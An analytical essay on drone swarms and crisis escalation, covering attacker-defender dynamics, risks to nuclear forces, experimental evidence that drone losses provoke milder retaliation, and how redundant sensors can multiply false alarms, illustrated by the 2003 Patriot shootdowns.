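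When both sides add forces, the attacker benefits as long as the defense has gaps, because it can push more forces through them. Once the defender has covered every approach as densely as is useful, further increases on both sides help the defender. Walling off half a border, for example, gains a defender little because the attacker can go around, so most of the benefit comes from completing the wall. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany's plan in 1940 took advantage of the gap.

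Missile defence may never reach that second stage. In a simple model that Garfinkel and Dafoe discuss, the defender divides its interceptors evenly among the incoming missiles, and each interceptor has the same chance of hitting its target. In the strait example, 100 interceptors with a 0.6 chance each would let 40 of 100 attackers through. If both sides double their forces, 80 of 200 get through. The proportion is the same, but each container now faces eight attackers, and B would lose about 250 of its 300 drones instead of 177. The defender could hardly fill the sky with enough interceptors to block every path, because they would get in one another's way.

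Defensive drones might stop more of an attacking swarm, because they can hover over the thing they are protecting, coordinate their movements and attack one intruder after another. If they had three chances at each attacker instead of one, the share getting through would fall from 40 per cent to 6.4 per cent, and a raid by 400 drones would do less harm than a raid by 100 does now. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this outcome "plausible but far from certain". They add that their analysis matters less if guns or other weapons turn out to be the main defence against swarms.

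Kallenborn's *Swords and Shields* gives more reasons to doubt that autonomy must favour the attacker. Defensive weapons can often stay in one place on familiar ground, which makes them cheaper and more reliable, and a defender can arrange the surroundings to confuse the attacker's sensors. But swarms that destroy air defences open the way for crewed aircraft, and states may start wars more readily if they can keep their own people at home.

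Even a strong defence would not remove the danger in the strait. Garfinkel and Dafoe treat the ease of attacking and the advantage of moving first as separate matters. B's defensive drones might beat any attack once they were flying, but they could not defend themselves while still in their containers. Both sides would then have excellent defences and a strong reason to strike before the other could launch its drones.

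Not all scholars agree that a growing advantage for attackers makes states steadily worse off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. In the model, states do best when defence is strong and worst when attackers have a moderate advantage, because they must then pay for large forces and still fight large wars. When attackers have a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and smaller. That result concerns how states fare overall over time, though, and offers little reassurance to anyone trying to prevent a particular war.

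### Threats to nuclear forces

Waiting too long is most dangerous for a state that might lose its nuclear weapons. A state with a second-strike capability could still retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack, so it can wait. But if a state doubts that it has this capability, it may see every unexplained attack near its nuclear forces as its last chance to use them.

Johnson (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that swarms could create this doubt without carrying a nuclear weapon or even aiming at one. A stronger state might send a swarm to destroy a weaker rival's air defences during a conventional campaign. The weaker state would see the defences around its nuclear forces disappearing and could not be sure that the campaign would stop there. It might then use its nuclear weapons for fear of losing them, a case of inadvertent escalation.

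Some targets are much more exposed than others. Mobile launchers move missiles around so that an enemy cannot find them. Johnson suggests that swarms could search for and track these launchers. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, accepts that drones could watch launchers for long periods but doubts that this would be enough. The attacker would have to follow all the launchers at once across a large country, pass their positions to its weapons and hit them before they moved, while the other side was trying to hide them. If the attacker missed a few, the surviving missiles could destroy several of its cities.

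Submarines are even harder to find, because water blocks most signals, batteries limit how far an underwater drone can go, and the ocean is very large. Johnson reports that some experts think large swarms could make submarines vulnerable, while others consider the chance of finding one on patrol negligible. John Gower, a retired British rear admiral, has argued that a fairly even spread of sensors might support a workable search without covering the whole ocean. Drones could also wait at the narrow passages that some submarines must use. But Horowitz points out that even this would take a great many sensors and better batteries, and Kallenborn adds that an attacker who had found every submarine would still have to destroy them all.

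Radars and command posts are especially vulnerable. Many are in fixed, known places, so the attacker doesn't have to search for them. A small drone can damage an antenna or an air intake, and Altmann and Sauer list both among the likely targets. Destroying a warning radar leaves the missiles intact, but it gives leaders less time and information to decide whether to fire them.

Some of these systems also serve conventional forces. In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, give the example of American early-warning satellites, which detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks. An enemy might attack such a system for purely conventional reasons, and the system's owner might conclude that a nuclear strike was coming.

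Johnson argues that a belief that nuclear forces are vulnerable would be destabilising even if no swarm could destroy them. This is plausible, because leaders act on what they believe, but it is not enough to show that a government would strike first. Governments have feared for their nuclear forces many times without firing them. They can also respond slowly, by building more weapons or hiding them better. SIPRI thinks that worry about advanced American conventional weapons is probably one reason for China's nuclear build-up. An arms race is expensive and dangerous, but it is a different risk from a decision to fire first in a crisis.

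The danger also depends on the size of the arsenal. SIPRI expects large and varied nuclear forces to remain fairly secure in the near term, while smaller ones such as those of India, North Korea and Pakistan may become more vulnerable. Johnson similarly argues that even if American underwater drones were hunting only Chinese submarines without nuclear missiles, Chinese commanders might fear for the few that carried them.

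### Operation Spiderweb

Ukraine's strike on Russian bomber bases on 1 June 2025 is the nearest thing to a test of these fears. The bombers were firing conventional missiles at Ukraine, but some also belonged to Russia's nuclear forces. Russia had revised its nuclear doctrine just over six months earlier. According to SIPRI, the new text put more emphasis on attacks from the air as a possible reason for using nuclear weapons and explicitly mentioned drones.

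Estimates of the damage vary widely. Ukraine's security service claimed that its 117 drones hit 41 aircraft. American officials told Reuters that the drones hit about 20 and destroyed about 10. Russia's defence ministry acknowledged only that several aircraft had caught fire at two of the bases. By the American figures, Ukraine used about six drones for each aircraft hit and about twelve for each one destroyed. Even at that rate, Russia lost far more than Ukraine did, since the drones were small and cheap and Russia no longer builds the Tu-95 and Tu-22M3 bombers that were among the losses.

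The bombers had the same weakness as the containers in the strait. Russia had parked a few very valuable aircraft in the open at known locations, where Ukraine could attack them with many cheap drones. The operation is strong evidence that small drones can produce a large first-strike advantage against such targets. It is much weaker evidence about swarms, because the drones did not coordinate with one another.

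Russia retaliated with conventional weapons. After a telephone call with Vladimir Putin on 4 June, Donald Trump said Putin had told him Russia would have to respond. On the night of 5 June Russia launched more than 400 drones and about 40 missiles at Ukraine, and its defence ministry called the raid a response to Ukrainian "terrorist acts". But by Ukraine's count Russia had launched 472 drones the night before Spiderweb, so the reprisal was not clearly an escalation. Delegations from the two countries had also met in Istanbul the day after the operation and agreed to exchange prisoners.

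Russia lost strategic bombers to a surprise drone attack and did not use nuclear weapons, even though its doctrine mentioned drones. This is good evidence that a successful drone attack on nuclear-capable forces does not always lead quickly to nuclear war.

Ukraine's raid on Russia is weak evidence about the cases that worry Johnson most. Russia kept its missile submarines and land-based missiles, so its ability to retaliate was never in doubt. Because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, Moscow had no reason to think the raid was the start of a nuclear attack. In terms of the *a*/*b* rule, Russia had little to gain by using nuclear weapons quickly, because it could still have used them later. The two countries had also been at war for more than three years, so the raid could not turn a crisis into a war.

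The result might be different under other conditions. If a nuclear-armed rival destroyed a third of a small state's bombers, the state had few other nuclear weapons, and more drones were on their way, its leaders would have to guess within minutes whether the rest of their force was next. We can infer almost nothing from Spiderweb about what they would do. Outsiders also cannot tell how close Russia came to a harsher response, because options that leaders consider and reject usually leave no public trace.

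### Confidence in surviving forces

Russia's restraint fits Horowitz's general argument about AI and nuclear weapons. He holds that AI's effect on the risk of nuclear war will depend fundamentally on how confident states are that they could retaliate. A confident state can be cautious with new technology, while one that fears for its nuclear forces is more likely to accept dangerous shortcuts, such as automating its warning systems or giving local commanders authority to launch.

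Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, had already reached a similar conclusion about autonomous systems. In his later article, Horowitz adds that people tend to expect too much of a new technology at first, too little after it disappoints them, and only later judge it correctly. The first period is the most dangerous in a crisis, because a government might believe its drones had found all of a rival's launchers when they had found only most of them, and gamble on a strike it would reject if better informed.

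Horowitz and Johnson agree that beliefs matter as much as hardware, but they differ over how easily a new weapon can shake those beliefs. Horowitz puts more weight on the practical obstacles to destroying a nuclear force and on military leaders' wish to keep control of their most powerful weapons. Johnson puts more weight on competition, which may push states to deploy unreliable systems before a rival does. Horowitz admits that there is not yet enough evidence to settle the matter, because states have only begun to bring AI into this area.

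Horowitz's argument is more reassuring about some states than others. The United States can probably remain confident in its submarines whatever happens to drone technology. He names North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, as states that might find automation more tempting because they see their forces as highly vulnerable. A rival's swarms would also threaten these states' forces most. If such a state automated its warnings to protect itself, it would be less likely to catch a false alarm, and its rivals would have a new reason to fear an attack its leaders never intended.

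## Judging whether cheap losses make force easier to use

Even a government that feels secure enough to wait may use force simply because its losses would be small. Sending a drone into danger is an easier decision than sending a pilot. But losing a drone is easier to accept, so its owner may have less reason to retaliate. Drones could therefore cause more clashes while making each one less dangerous, and the overall risk depends on which effect is larger.

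### Four ways drones can change a crisis

*Remote Controlled Restraint* (Lin-Greenberg, 2019), a political science dissertation, compares drones with crewed aircraft and ground troops doing the same job, and proposes four mechanisms. Leaders start more operations because they risk no deaths or prisoners on their own side (increased initiation). They use force more precisely or not at all, because a drone can watch a place for hours and show them what is there (tailored targeting). A government that loses a drone retaliates less than one that loses a crewed aircraft (restrained retaliation). Rivals expect that milder response, so they are more willing to shoot at drones (amplified aggression).

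Lin-Greenberg concludes that drones make clashes more frequent but less likely to grow into wider conflicts. The evidence on targeting comes from American and Israeli history, while experiments test the other three mechanisms. In principle, the effect of targeting could go either way, because better intelligence can also reveal targets that leaders would otherwise have left alone.

### Willingness to start an operation

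In October 2018 Lin-Greenberg asked 78 American military officers whether they would recommend attacking a hostile state's chemical weapons plant. Every officer read that the mission had a moderate chance of success and that the enemy had a 50 per cent chance of attacking the American force. The scenarios differed only in the type of force, which was assigned at random. Two of 25 officers would have sent special operations troops, 8 of 26 would have sent crewed bombers, and 17 of 27 would have sent drones.

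The groups were small, so the true share of officers willing to send drones could plausibly be anywhere from about 43 to 80 per cent. But the officers' comments support the explanation. A third of those offered drones mentioned the low risk to American forces, and some who rejected the bombers suggested using drones instead.

When 303 members of the public answered the same question, the type of force made no clear difference. Lin-Greenberg suspected that the question was unrealistic, since governments don't ask the public whether to launch a raid. A second survey therefore asked 1,609 Americans whether they approved of the government's plan, and also varied its chance of success:

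| Force | Approval with a low chance of success | Approval with a high chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Ground troops | 16% | 53% |
| Crewed aircraft | 20% | 61% |
| Drones | 40% | 77% |

Replacing ground troops with drones raised approval by about 24 percentage points, while a better chance of success raised it by at least 37. People preferred ground troops who would probably succeed over drones that would probably fail. Both effects could apply to a swarm if leaders believe that enough of its drones will get through.

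Lin-Greenberg also ran a wargame in which seven teams of people with military experience planned a flight to photograph a suspected terrorist training camp near a hostile border. Six teams sent only a drone, and the seventh sent a drone and a crewed aircraft. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the teams had to choose between the two aircraft. The game shows which one they preferred, but not whether they would have cancelled the flight if drones had been unavailable.

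### Reactions to a lost drone

In the same survey, the officers considered what the United States should do after a rival shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft in international airspace. Some read about a Global Hawk drone, and others about a crewed U-2 whose pilot had died, been captured or been rescued by American forces.

When the pilot died, 17 of 21 officers wanted at least a show of military force, including 12 who wanted an air strike on the missile site. When the aircraft was a drone, 7 of 19 wanted a military response, including 4 who wanted a strike. Even when American forces rescued the pilot, 10 of 19 officers wanted a military response. Lin-Greenberg suggests that a rival that fires at a crewed aircraft has shown it is willing to kill, whether or not anyone dies. The pattern was the same in the larger public survey. When the rival was weak, 30 per cent of respondents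 wanted a strike over a dead pilot and 10 per cent over a drone.

*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) describes more fully how the seven teams, 28 people in all, reacted to a similar event. A fictional state called Katunia shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring country allied with the United States. The aircraft was a Predator drone for four teams and a crewed plane with four people aboard for the other three. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response.

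All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, and two also sent forces into Katunia to recover the bodies. None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended a strike, and one player said, "We are not going to war over a Predator."

Seven games are too few for precise estimates, but the result is unlikely to be due to chance. If the type of aircraft made no difference, and three teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, the probability that they would be exactly the three that had lost a crew is 1 in 35. A survey of 158 American officers, reported in the same article, found a difference in the same direction.

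The teams that lost drones still wanted to respond. One moved its flights away from the border. Another planned to escort future drones with fighter jets and threatened to use force next time. Escorts would expose pilots to the danger the drones had avoided, so a mild response to the first incident could make the next one worse.

The games also had no opposing team, so they don't show whether the American officers' restraint would calm Katunia or encourage it to shoot down another drone. Elected leaders, who have to worry more about public opinion, might react differently from officers, and so might leaders of other countries.

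### Readiness to shoot at drones

The officers also answered a question about an armed aircraft that was approaching a coalition base in the Middle East and ignoring radio calls. Only 4 of 39 thought that shooting it down could be appropriate if it was a crewed jet, compared with 20 of 39 if it was a drone. The difference among the public was smaller but still large, at 9 per cent for the jet and 36 per cent for the drone.

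In the wargames, the three teams facing a crewed jet looked for innocent explanations, such as that the pilot was lost, had a broken radio or wanted to defect. The four teams facing a drone were quicker to assume hostile intent, and only one of them discussed whether shooting it down might cause escalation. Some of their plans also skipped warning shots, because a drone has no pilot on board to see them.

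Drones can go astray too. In *Armed UAVs in conflict escalation and inter-State crisis* (2018), Woodhams and Borrie describe an unarmed Indian drone that crossed the disputed border with China in December 2017. China accused India of invading its airspace, while India said it had lost control of the drone because of a technical failure. Diplomats settled the matter. In a worse crisis, officers who assumed that a stray drone was attacking would have less time to discover their mistake.

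### How the effects combine

Restraint after each loss doesn't guarantee less escalation overall, because drones may also make losses much more common. Multiplying the officers' answers gives a rough idea of how this could happen:

| Step | Crewed aircraft | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Would launch the mission | 31% | 63% |
| Would consider shooting down an intruder | 10% | 51% |
| Would respond to the loss with a show of force or a strike | 81% | 37% |
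| All three steps | about 3% | about 12% |

On these figures, 100 chances to launch a mission would lead to about 12 military responses with drones and about 3 with crewed aircraft. This is despite officers being less than half as likely to respond militarily to the loss of a drone as to the loss of a crewed aircraft.

This calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. The three questions described different situations, the groups were small, and officers named the strongest action they thought appropriate against the intruder, which might not have been their first. A clash that kills a pilot is also more dangerous than one that destroys a machine. If the deadly clash were five times as likely to grow into a war, the crewed aircraft would still be the riskier choice. But the calculation shows that evidence of restrained retaliation alone can't establish that drones make a crisis safer.

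### The Global Hawk, the Reaper and other real losses

Real incidents offer some support for the idea that governments care less about lost drones. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia denied losing any aircraft. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and a pilot died. Russia then bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria and announced sanctions against Turkey. The pilot's death may not explain the whole difference, because the jet was also the second Russian aircraft Turkey had shot down within weeks.

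On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk, a reconnaissance drone worth about $130 million, at a time of high tension between the two countries. The United States responded with a cyberattack. According to The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022), a wider war did not follow because the aircraft was a drone. Donald Trump similarly said "We had nobody in the drone" and that a crew would have made a big difference.

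According to a paper published by The Forge, an Australian defence website, Trump ordered a strike on Iran after it shot down an American drone, then cancelled the strike less than an hour before it was due to take place. The paper treats the incident as an example of moral hazard, in which people take greater risks because they do not bear the consequences themselves. It argues that Iran fired because it expected little reaction to the loss of a drone, and misjudged how the United States would respond.

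The absence of a crew may have both encouraged Iran to fire and later helped persuade Trump to hold back. The evidence about Trump is better because he spoke publicly about the lack of a crew, while the account of Iran's reasoning comes from outside analysts.

In March 2023 a Russian fighter collided with an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea while trying to dump fuel on its sensors. The Forge suggests that Russian commanders expected no severe response because no American lives were at risk. This is again an inference about motives, but the incident fits both amplified aggression, since Russia took a risk with an American aircraft, and restrained retaliation, since Washington protested without using force. The collision could easily have killed the Russian pilot, which would have made the incident much more serious for both governments.

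A case from February 2018 shows why it matters which side is reacting. Israel shot down an Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria, then bombed the airbase the drone had taken off from. During that raid, Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16, and Israel responded by striking Syrian air defences and military positions near Damascus. Although Iran had lost the drone, Israel escalated because the drone had entered Israeli airspace.

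If a drone's owner retaliates with restraint when the drone is lost, that is no reason to expect restraint from the state the drone was threatening. Woodhams and Borrie make the general point that a state can reduce the danger to its own personnel without reducing the danger of retaliation.

### From one aircraft to a swarm

The Global Hawk was a single, unarmed aircraft that cost $130 million, while a swarm may consist of hundreds of cheap, armed drones. The differences in number and weapons matter much more than the difference in price. Price gives little cause for concern, since a government that can accept the loss of a $130 million drone should find it easier to accept the loss of a cheap one.

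In the dissertation, Lin-Greenberg expected states to respond to repeated drone losses with tit-for-tat measures at worst, because no crew would die. But in the later article, Lin-Greenberg accepts that mounting losses could bring a stronger response if they leave a state unable to carry out its operations, and that a state with few drones may reach this point sooner.

In the strait, suppose B shoots down eight of A's 300 drones every week and A can replace only three, so A's force shrinks by five a week. No single week's losses are worth going to war over, but after 20 weeks A has 200 drones left. If A's commanders believe they need 200 to defend the coast, they have a military reason to stop B that they didn't have at the start.

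B may not expect A to retaliate, because A has not done so for any of the 160 drones B has shot down. If A then strikes B's missile batteries, B will see the attack as sudden and unprovoked, while A will see it as overdue. This would be inadvertent escalation, caused by a threshold that A never announced and may not have known it had.

Fast losses raise a different problem. If B shoots down 30 drones in one night, A loses a tenth of its force and can't tell whether B is about to attack the rest. Lin-Greenberg notes that governments can avoid pressure to retaliate by keeping a drone's loss quiet, but that is much harder when 30 drones fall into a busy strait.

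The restraining effect disappears when weapons kill people. If one of A's drones sinks a patrol boat and 12 sailors drown, B's public will not be comforted that the drone had no crew. The effect also covers only part of A's own force. The 200 drones in the air have nobody aboard, but technicians and guards work around the containers that hold the other 100. An attack on the containers would kill some of them, and A would then have deaths to avenge in addition to its equipment losses.

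Lin-Greenberg recognises that restraint may fail when an attack destroys drone facilities tied to a state's wider command network, or when a state believes that drone strikes threaten its existence. Restraint also depends on people being able to decide against a strike. The wargame teams had half an hour to do this, but commanders of a swarm programmed to return fire would not have that time.

### The debate over low-cost war

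A broader worry is that autonomous weapons will make wars more common over time, whatever happens in any one crisis. Altmann and Sauer linked lower casualties on the attacker's side to surprise attack. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues argue that lower casualties would also make it politically easier to keep fighting wars of aggression.

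The consequences depend on how evenly matched the states are. A strong state could invade a weak one with less opposition at home, and the weak state, unable to inflict many casualties on the battlefield, might turn to terrorism. Between states of similar strength, Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect more low-intensity conflicts, any of which could grow into a larger war.

They assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons would kill no more civilians than human soldiers would, and their argument doesn't depend on the weapons being unlawful. Better weapons would make the problem worse, because they could replace more soldiers. Even if each war became less deadly, the total harm could rise if wars became more frequent. Five wars that each killed 3,000 people would be worse than one that killed 10,000.

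The surveys only partly support these arguments about incentives. Officers were much more willing to send drones than troops, and the larger public sample also approved more of using drones than troops. But the chance of success affected public approval more than the type of force did, and the smaller public sample was about as willing to send ground troops as drones. Public dislike of casualties may therefore be a weaker obstacle to war than Simmons-Edler and colleagues suppose.

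Another objection is that drones don't always keep soldiers out of danger. Lin-Greenberg observes that they often operate alongside crewed forces, although they increasingly replace them. If A sends its drones across the strait with crewed ships, its sailors are still at risk and a war could still be unpopular at home. But adding drones can also make a crewed force more willing to fight. The same article cites the political scientist Jason Lyall, who suggests that cheap drones supporting ordinary forces make it easier to restart frozen conflicts.

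RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026) notes that uncrewed weapons might affect leaders' readiness to use lethal force, but that the effect remains unclear. That seems right, because the experiments measured how people choose between weapons in an invented crisis, not whether countries with more drones start more wars.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues recommend that states keep a significant number of people on the battlefield. This could make leaders more reluctant to start a war, but the wargames suggest that it would also make them more likely to retaliate once fighting began. The recommendation makes most sense where the main danger is a deliberate decision to attack, and less sense in the strait, where neither government wants a war and the main danger is that a clash escalates.

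### Facts an assessor should collect

The number of flights is a good first thing to check. Iran has hundreds of crewed aircraft but rarely sent them into Pakistan's airspace. In 2017, after building up its drone fleet, it sent drones in several times, according to Lin-Greenberg. Pakistan shot one down that June, and Iran made no public comment. If A used to send two crewed flights a month towards B's coast and now sends 20 drones, the risk from each flight would have to fall by 90 per cent to keep the total risk the same.

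An assessor also needs to know B's rules for opening fire, including whether commanders must try to contact A before they shoot at a drone and whether a junior officer can give the order. A rule that allows them to fire at drones without warning will produce more incidents, including some caused only by a lost signal.

The next step is to establish who could die, which depends on whether the drones carry weapons, how close they fly to crewed ships and aircraft, and how many people work at the launch sites. Crewed escorts matter especially because a government may add them after its first losses and so give up much of the benefit of using drones.

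An assessor should also estimate the rate of drone losses each side can sustain, by comparing losses with replacements and judging how many drones each state thinks it needs. Past behaviour is also useful evidence, especially if a government has ignored earlier losses or its leaders have publicly promised to avenge the next one.

If A's drones are unarmed, stay away from crewed ships and fly about as often as its crewed aircraft used to, restraint will probably matter more than any additional clashes. If A arms the drones, keeps them close to B's ships and sends ten times as many flights, the additional clashes will probably matter more, even if A is willing to lose every drone it sends.

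## Finding where spare drones and sensors add risk

A government that can accept losing drones can also buy more of them than a mission needs. The extra drones and sensors provide redundancy, which lets the swarm keep working when some fail or an enemy destroys them. Engineers rely on redundancy to make airliners safe, and it is one of the main attractions of a swarm. But each extra drone is another possible source of false warnings, and if all the drones share a fault, they can make the same mistake and appear to confirm an attack that isn't happening.

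### Why spares usually help

Suppose a car has two brake circuits, either of which can stop it, and each has a 1 in 10 chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1/10 × 1/10, or 1 in 100. With a third such circuit, the chance that all three fail is 1 in 1,000. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* takes this example from the political scientist Jonathan Bendor.

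Redundancy can also catch wrong answers. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) traces this idea to the mathematician John von Neumann, who wanted to build a reliable computer from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. In 1956 he proposed feeding the same information to several identical machines and accepting the answer most of them gave.

A swarm needs protection against both lost drones and false alarms. If 10 of A's 200 airborne drones crash, the other 190 can cover the gaps. But if one drone falsely reports an attack, the others help only if the software checks their observations before it responds.

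### False alarms among 200 drones

Suppose each of A's 200 drones has a 0.001 chance per hour of wrongly reporting an attack, which is an average of one error per drone in about six weeks of continuous flying. The chance that none of the 200 makes this error in a given hour is 0.999 multiplied by itself 200 times, or about 0.82, so the chance of at least one false warning is about 18 per cent an hour. For a group of 30 drones it would be 3 per cent. The larger swarm copes better with losses but is about six times as likely to raise a false alarm.

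If A keeps 200 drones in the air for ten hours, the chance of at least one false warning rises to 86 per cent. A swarm that responded to any single warning would probably respond to a false one during that time.

A could instead require warnings from three different drones within the same hour. If the drones err independently, the chance of no false warnings in an hour is 0.819, of exactly one is 0.164, and of exactly two is 0.016. That leaves about 0.001 for three or more. A would then expect a false alarm about once in 880 hours instead of once in five or six.

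The rule also makes a real attack easier to miss. Suppose only five drones can see an attack, and each has a 60 per cent chance of recognising it. At least one will recognise it 99 per cent of the time, but at least three will do so only 68 per cent of the time. A frightened government will be tempted to relax the rule, and Schelling thought this kind of adjustment could make each rival's fear increase the other's.

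### Failures with a shared cause

The three-warning rule works only if the drones' errors are independent. Suppose in one hour out of every 100, sun glare off the sea makes every drone report a missile launch. The table shows the hourly chance of a false alarm with and without the glare.

| Warnings required | Independent errors only | With glare that fools every drone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 19% |
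| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 0.0002% | 1.0% |

With glare, the three-warning rule produces ten times as many false alarms as A expected. Requiring five warnings almost eliminates the independent errors but barely changes the total. Even if A required all 200 drones to agree, the 1 per cent would remain. A fault in shared software would have the same effect.

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan considered proposals to post more guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He described three ways redundancy can backfire. The first is common-mode failure, in which one cause makes many supposedly independent units fail or err together. People may also rely on somebody else to check, or take more risks because they feel protected.

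Extra units can create a common-mode failure. Downer gives the example of an aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a 1 in 10 chance of failing, and 1 failure in 10 is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With two engines, the chance of disaster is about 2.8 per cent. With four, it is about 3.9 per cent, because the extra engines increase the risk of an explosion by more than they reduce the risk of losing all power. Boeing's engines were far more reliable, but it used the same reasoning when it gave its 777 two engines instead of three or four.

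Spare drones make a swarm more reliable when one crashes, because its neighbours take over. But they add risk if the whole swarm acts on a false attack warning from a single drone, since each extra drone is another possible source of one.

Identical software is an obvious shared cause of failure. In June 1996, the guidance computer of Europe's new Ariane 5 rocket and its identical backup shut down within milliseconds of each other because each had produced a number too large for it to handle, and the rocket broke up. The environment can be a shared cause too. In 1982, volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a Boeing 747 over the Indian Ocean, although they restarted once the aircraft descended out of the cloud. The industry had thought losing all four engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault.

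### How one drone's error gains authority

Drones can lose their independence by sharing data. Suppose one of A's drones sees a flash on B's coast and classifies it as a missile launch. It sends nearby drones that conclusion without the image. A second drone has a blurred view of the same place, which its software would normally ignore. Because of the first drone's report, the software classifies the blur as a launch too. A third drone now has two reports and needs even less evidence of its own.

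The swarm has its three warnings, although only one drone detected anything unusual. If that drone treats the other two reports as confirmation, it counts repetitions of its own error as further evidence.

Some invented figures show how much false confidence this creates. Suppose the chance that B is attacking is 1 in 1,000 before any warning arrives, and a drone is 20 times as likely to report a launch when there is one as when there isn't. One report changes the odds of an attack from 1:999 to 20:999, a chance of about 2 per cent. Three independent reports multiply the odds by 20 three times, to 8,000:999, or about 89 per cent. If the second and third drones only repeat the first drone's report, the chance is still about 2 per cent, but a commander who treats the three reports as independent will think it is about 89 per cent.

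### People who trust the backup

Sagan calls the second problem social shirking. People, unlike most machine parts, may take less care when they know they have a backup, because they expect somebody else to catch a mistake. If five of A's operators watch the same swarm, each may see a warning and assume that one of the others is checking it, and the warning may go unchecked.

The third problem is that people who feel protected take more risks. In the passages that Farnam Street reprints, Sagan's main example is the space shuttle Challenger. The night before its launch in January 1986, engineers warned that cold might stop a rubber seal in a booster rocket from closing properly. Four senior managers at the booster's manufacturer had supported a delay, but changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them that there was a second seal. The cold weakened both seals, and the shuttle exploded.

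A commander in the strait might make the same mistake by adopting the three-warning rule and then deciding that nobody needs to review the alarms. Suppose that under the single-warning rule an operator reviewed every alarm and caught 95 per cent of the false ones. Allowing for the glare, the chance of a mistaken response was about 1 per cent an hour. With three warnings and no operator, it is about 1.1 per cent, so dropping the review has cancelled the whole benefit of the new rule, even though the commander feels safer.

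If the operator stayed and remained just as alert, the chance would fall to about 0.06 per cent. That estimate is optimistic, because the operator would find it harder to doubt an alarm from 200 drones than an alarm from one.

The strength of these effects in practice is uncertain. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a growing guard force and found support for two of Sagan's three claims. When the force outgrew its managers' ability to supervise it, infiltrators got in more easily and security fell. Shirking alone only wasted effort, but it made infiltration worse because managers responded by hiring more guards. Risk-taking alone did not make the system backfire, though it left the site more exposed to other failures. Ghaffarzadegan recommended expanding supervision along with the force, which for A would mean adding operators as well as drones.

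Replying to Sagan in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) objected that no public data showed how strong the effects Sagan described were. In Sagan's illustration, each additional guard lowers everybody's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. If each new guard instead makes the others 5 per cent less effective than they were, a larger force becomes almost perfect. Bunn added that having more people makes it possible to require two for any critical task. Extra drones can likewise make a swarm safer if A uses them to get a second view of a suspected attack.

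### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The American Patriot air-defence system shows how these problems combine in a war, although it is not a swarm. Patriot units share information, and their software classifies what the radar detects. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it.

On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado jet that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the software's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered such missiles from all over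 the world. The Tornado's descent met those criteria. The crew sent an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

Several safeguards failed together. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power that set off no cockpit warning. An unencrypted code might have identified the aircraft, but the battery had not loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which probably weakened two separate checks. Its absence may explain the missing codes, and it also left the battery's crew without a wider picture of the airspace that could have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft.

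The inquiry found that the crew had followed the rules. Their training had taught them to fire early and trust the system, with little attention to false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. FlightGlobal reported that the operators were newly trained, were monitoring up to 50 tracks, and had engaged a real missile the day before.

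*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command also cleared the crew and attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's IFF failure. The British inquiry, by contrast, listed eight contributory factors.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq and killed its pilot, Nathan White. According to Central Command's findings, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which also recorded it as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the supposed missile was aimed at it. The matching reports made operators at all three sites "increasingly confident" that the missile was real, and the centre ordered two launches.

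Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, gives a different account of how the firing began. Hawley, an engineering psychologist, led the US Army's work on operator vigilance after the shootdowns. According to Hawley, radar interference had created a false missile track. After the loss of the Tornado, units had kept their launchers on standby so that commanders could take a second look before anything fired. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile to intercept, and the missile found the F/A-18 instead.

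The two accounts differ on whether anyone meant to fire. If Hawley is right, a precaution commanders introduced after the first accident helped cause the second.

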